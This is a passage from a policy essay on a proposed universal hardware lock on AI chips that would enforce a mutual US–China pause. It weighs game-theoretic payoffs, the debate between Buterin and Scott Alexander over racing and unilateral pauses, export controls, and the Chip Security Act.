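If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

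Inspections can solve this problem if they catch a cheat early enough for the other side to respond. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make a bomb from its uranium, and plan their visits accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. They would prefer chips that prevent violations.

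Buterin's lock would rule out the two outcomes in which one country pauses while the other races. The countries could then only both pause, for a payoff of 3 each, or both race, for a payoff of 1 each, so both should accept the lock. Each would give up its own exemption in exchange for the other doing the same.

A country might still refuse if it expected to win. Suppose winning the race is worth 4, while losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The 1 in the bottom right cell then represents a one-in-four chance of winning. An American president who put that chance above 75 per cent would expect more than 3 from racing and would reject the lock. A long lead alone would not justify this, because the president would also have to believe that the risk of catastrophe was below 25 per cent.

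The lock would not have to be perfect. If the United States obeyed it but China had a probability *q* of secretly escaping, accepting it would be worth 3(1 − *q*) to the United States. That is better than racing, which is worth 1, as long as *q* is below two-thirds. If the United States were in a stronger position and valued racing at 2, it would accept the lock only if *q* was below one-third. The countries whose consent matters most will therefore probably demand the most reliable lock.

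An equal percentage cut would preserve the American lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data putting the US share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. After a 90 per cent cut, the United States would have 7.5 per cent of the original total and China 1.5 per cent, still five to one. That should make the United States more willing to accept the lock and China less willing. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest offering states subsidised access to the most advanced models if they agree not to develop such models themselves. This might attract smaller countries, but China would probably want more than access to American models.

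Politicians may also want to restrict their successors. The political scientist Tom Ginsburg has argued that parties sometimes create strong courts as insurance, because they may lose the next election. A president who distrusted the opposition would have a similar reason to give up the power to exempt the military from a halt, unless they expected to stay in office indefinitely.

### Equal limits or a trusted lead

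Many people who fear superintelligence think the safest course is for a responsible country or company to reach it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies needed a comfortable lead over China, because he expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. With that lead, they could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Later, they could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building superintelligence themselves.

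The blogger Scott Alexander emphasises companies more. In autumn 2026 he criticised a position he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), whose supporters want worried companies, employees and countries to stop advancing AI even if their rivals continue. Alexander defended a fallback called Plan C. As Buterin summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about alignment (making AI act on human values) would first extend their lead. They would pause together when AI was about to become dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up.

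In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that instead of Plan C he would prefer a mutual pause that included governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if negotiations fail, he does not think the better side should surrender, just as he would not ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

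Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of Alexander's case but accepts what he considers its strongest point, that a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, so many of the good outcomes still available depend on careful developers being in front. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason: safety measures take time and money that a company with competitors close behind may not be able to spare. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

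Buterin replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way. A race fails this test, since the other side may have equally good reasons to think it is right. Buterin says he is only moderately confident in the essay's arguments.

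A rival has another reason for distrust. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a small lead can grow until the leader dominates everyone. This makes it dangerous to pause alone, as Alexander fears, and very hard for anyone else to rely on the leader's promise to use its power well.

Pace offers a different nuclear comparison, in which one country secretly builds enough bombs to threaten human extinction and seize power, and another builds its own stockpile so that it can seize power first. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the first country should then reward the second or punish it too. A practical objection to Plan C is that it might give researchers very little time. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to spend on safety.

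Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between surrender and racing, in which a company stops training more capable models but resumes if its competitors don't follow. He expects companies to find such a promise difficult, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence of what their competitors were doing. With Buterin's lock, they wouldn't have to make that judgement, because everyone's covered chips would stop if the same signatures were missing.

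Alexander could therefore support a universal lock without abandoning his argument, because it would enforce the mutual pause he prefers. He and Buterin would still disagree about whether a safety-minded company should keep racing in the years before the lock was ready.

### Controls that are meant to be unequal

Supporters of export controls want the American and Chinese militaries to have different access to chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott said that the race "to control machine intelligence" would have a winner and that the United States must not lose. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also includes Senator Elizabeth Warren's opening statement, in which she said she had never met an American who wanted to let "the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us".

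This is a serious argument against equal limits. American officials have a duty to protect Americans, and a Chinese army with better AI would threaten them in a way that their own army does not. Export controls also don't need China's agreement, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate, and China could spend that time buying chips.

But smugglers evade export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking chips, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024. Even perfect export controls would not prevent a catastrophe caused by an American laboratory or the American military. Someone can support both export controls and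 domestic ones. Warren, who wants strict export controls, also said that the country needed to rein in AI development at home.

### Objections to any lock

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building a kill switch into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Buterin's lock has no "off" command for a hacker to steal, though a hacker could still try to block the signatures.

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro argues that locks would raise the cost of American chips and make foreign buyers fear that Washington could shut down their computers. American officials have expressed the same fear about Chinese-made cars and port cranes. Castro is criticizing proposals for individual licences. A universal lock would ease buyers' fear of being singled out, but it would not remove the added cost, and a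 manufacturer outside the scheme could advertise unlocked chips.

China's government has already objected to the possibility of an American lock. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode suggests that Beijing would reject a lock under American control, but it is not evidence of how Beijing would respond if offered one of the keys.

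Some people may fear a central switch more than unequal rules. When governments apply different rules, a researcher or company that one government shuts down may be able to work somewhere else. A universal lock could stop work in most of those places at once. Even if the lock treated everyone equally, a group of governments that took control of the signers and had a stockpile of unlocked chips could halt everyone else and continue its own work.

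The public may oppose a chip lock, as the history of the Clipper Chip suggests. In the 1990s the American government promoted this encryption device, which had a built-in way for officials to read messages, but gave up after fierce opposition. A chip lock would not reveal anyone's data, but its designers would have to convince a public that remembers such schemes. Buterin has some sympathy with the wider concern about central power. His December 2025 reply to Sanders also emphasised decentralised computing power, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

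### Where governments stand

Congress is considering a much weaker chip control. On the day of the Nvidia hearing, Tim Scott agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. He had not signalled his support before, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three bills had become law by 4 December.

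The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

One way to track a chip is to time its reply to a signal. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 0.8 milliseconds can be no more than 80 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Manufacturers could add this check through a software update. Owners of data centres with no outside connection could rely on audits instead.

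*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. The bill covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so an American military data centre in the United States would not have to comply. Rehman objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips elsewhere.

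A clause in an earlier version of the Act bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring security features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this clause and says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the wording doesn't forbid them, and Congress could still require a lock in another law. The clause does suggest that the sponsors expected a lock to be unpopular, even among people willing to track chips.

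The chip industry's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. Industry claims that a lock is impossible deserve similar scrutiny, although a lock that could resist a state would be far harder to build than a location check.

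The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The remark in the title describes the worst outcome in the table, in which one country stops while another races. Britain could avoid that outcome only through a lock that also covered American chips, which it cannot impose alone.

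Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, urges the new Congress to pause AI by targeting chips. He and his co-authors propose a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would switch from making chips for training AI to making chips that can only run approved models. His team estimates that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips, so he thinks the plan would not depend on trusting China. But whoever approved the models could still favour models belonging to an army.

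Krueger also argues that voters want a pause. In the November elections, 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Pressure like this could make it riskier for politicians to refuse a pause. The votes are weaker evidence that people would accept a lock on their own military, since a person can dislike a nearby data centre and still want the army to have the best AI.

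Officials who support binding militaries have mostly focused on weapons rather than compute. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Neither step limits the size of the models a military may train. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed might, but only if its wording covers federal agencies.

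### Routes to adoption

Governments might agree more easily before they know whom a lock will restrain. Locked chips would take five to seven years to become common, and neither the United States nor China can be certain of leading the race by then. Signers could keep approving every chip in the meantime, so accepting the lock early would barely constrain them at first. This is close to Hayek's idea of making laws without knowing whom they will affect. It works less well if both countries are overconfident, for example if each believes it has more than a 75 per cent chance of winning.

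A few states could start the scheme and admit others later. The founders could agree not to use the lock until the United States and China had both joined, so that no member would have to pause while a major rival kept developing AI. China would have good reason to distrust a system its rivals had designed, even if they published the design. It would probably want a real share of the keys from the day it joined, and a say in any changes the founders had already made.

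The concentrated supply chain offers a faster route, because Nvidia could make a lock a condition of sale and already has considerable power over its customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that companies renting out Nvidia chips must name their customers before they receive the chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require chip rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling.

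The American government could use the same suppliers to spread a lock to other countries. Under the MATCH Act, partner countries would have 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. But Washington could use the same influence to get unlocked chips for its own military, so other countries would want to inspect the factories.

The companies may resist less once a rule looks inevitable. Senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill and now claimed to support it, though Huang said he did not recall the comment. Some developers want legislation themselves. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a five-part proposal for what legislation should include. A company that would like to slow down has the same reason as a country to want a rule that also binds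 its competitors.

A serious accident could change minds more quickly than any of this. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban applied equally to all three, but they could continue testing underground. An AI disaster could similarly persuade leaders that racing was more dangerous than they had thought. But they might also decide that they needed military AI to prevent another disaster, and exempt it from the control.

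Governments could not put locks into millions of chips in the weeks after a disaster. Unless manufacturers had already installed the locks, officials would have to close data centres one at a time, and could leave the military's open.
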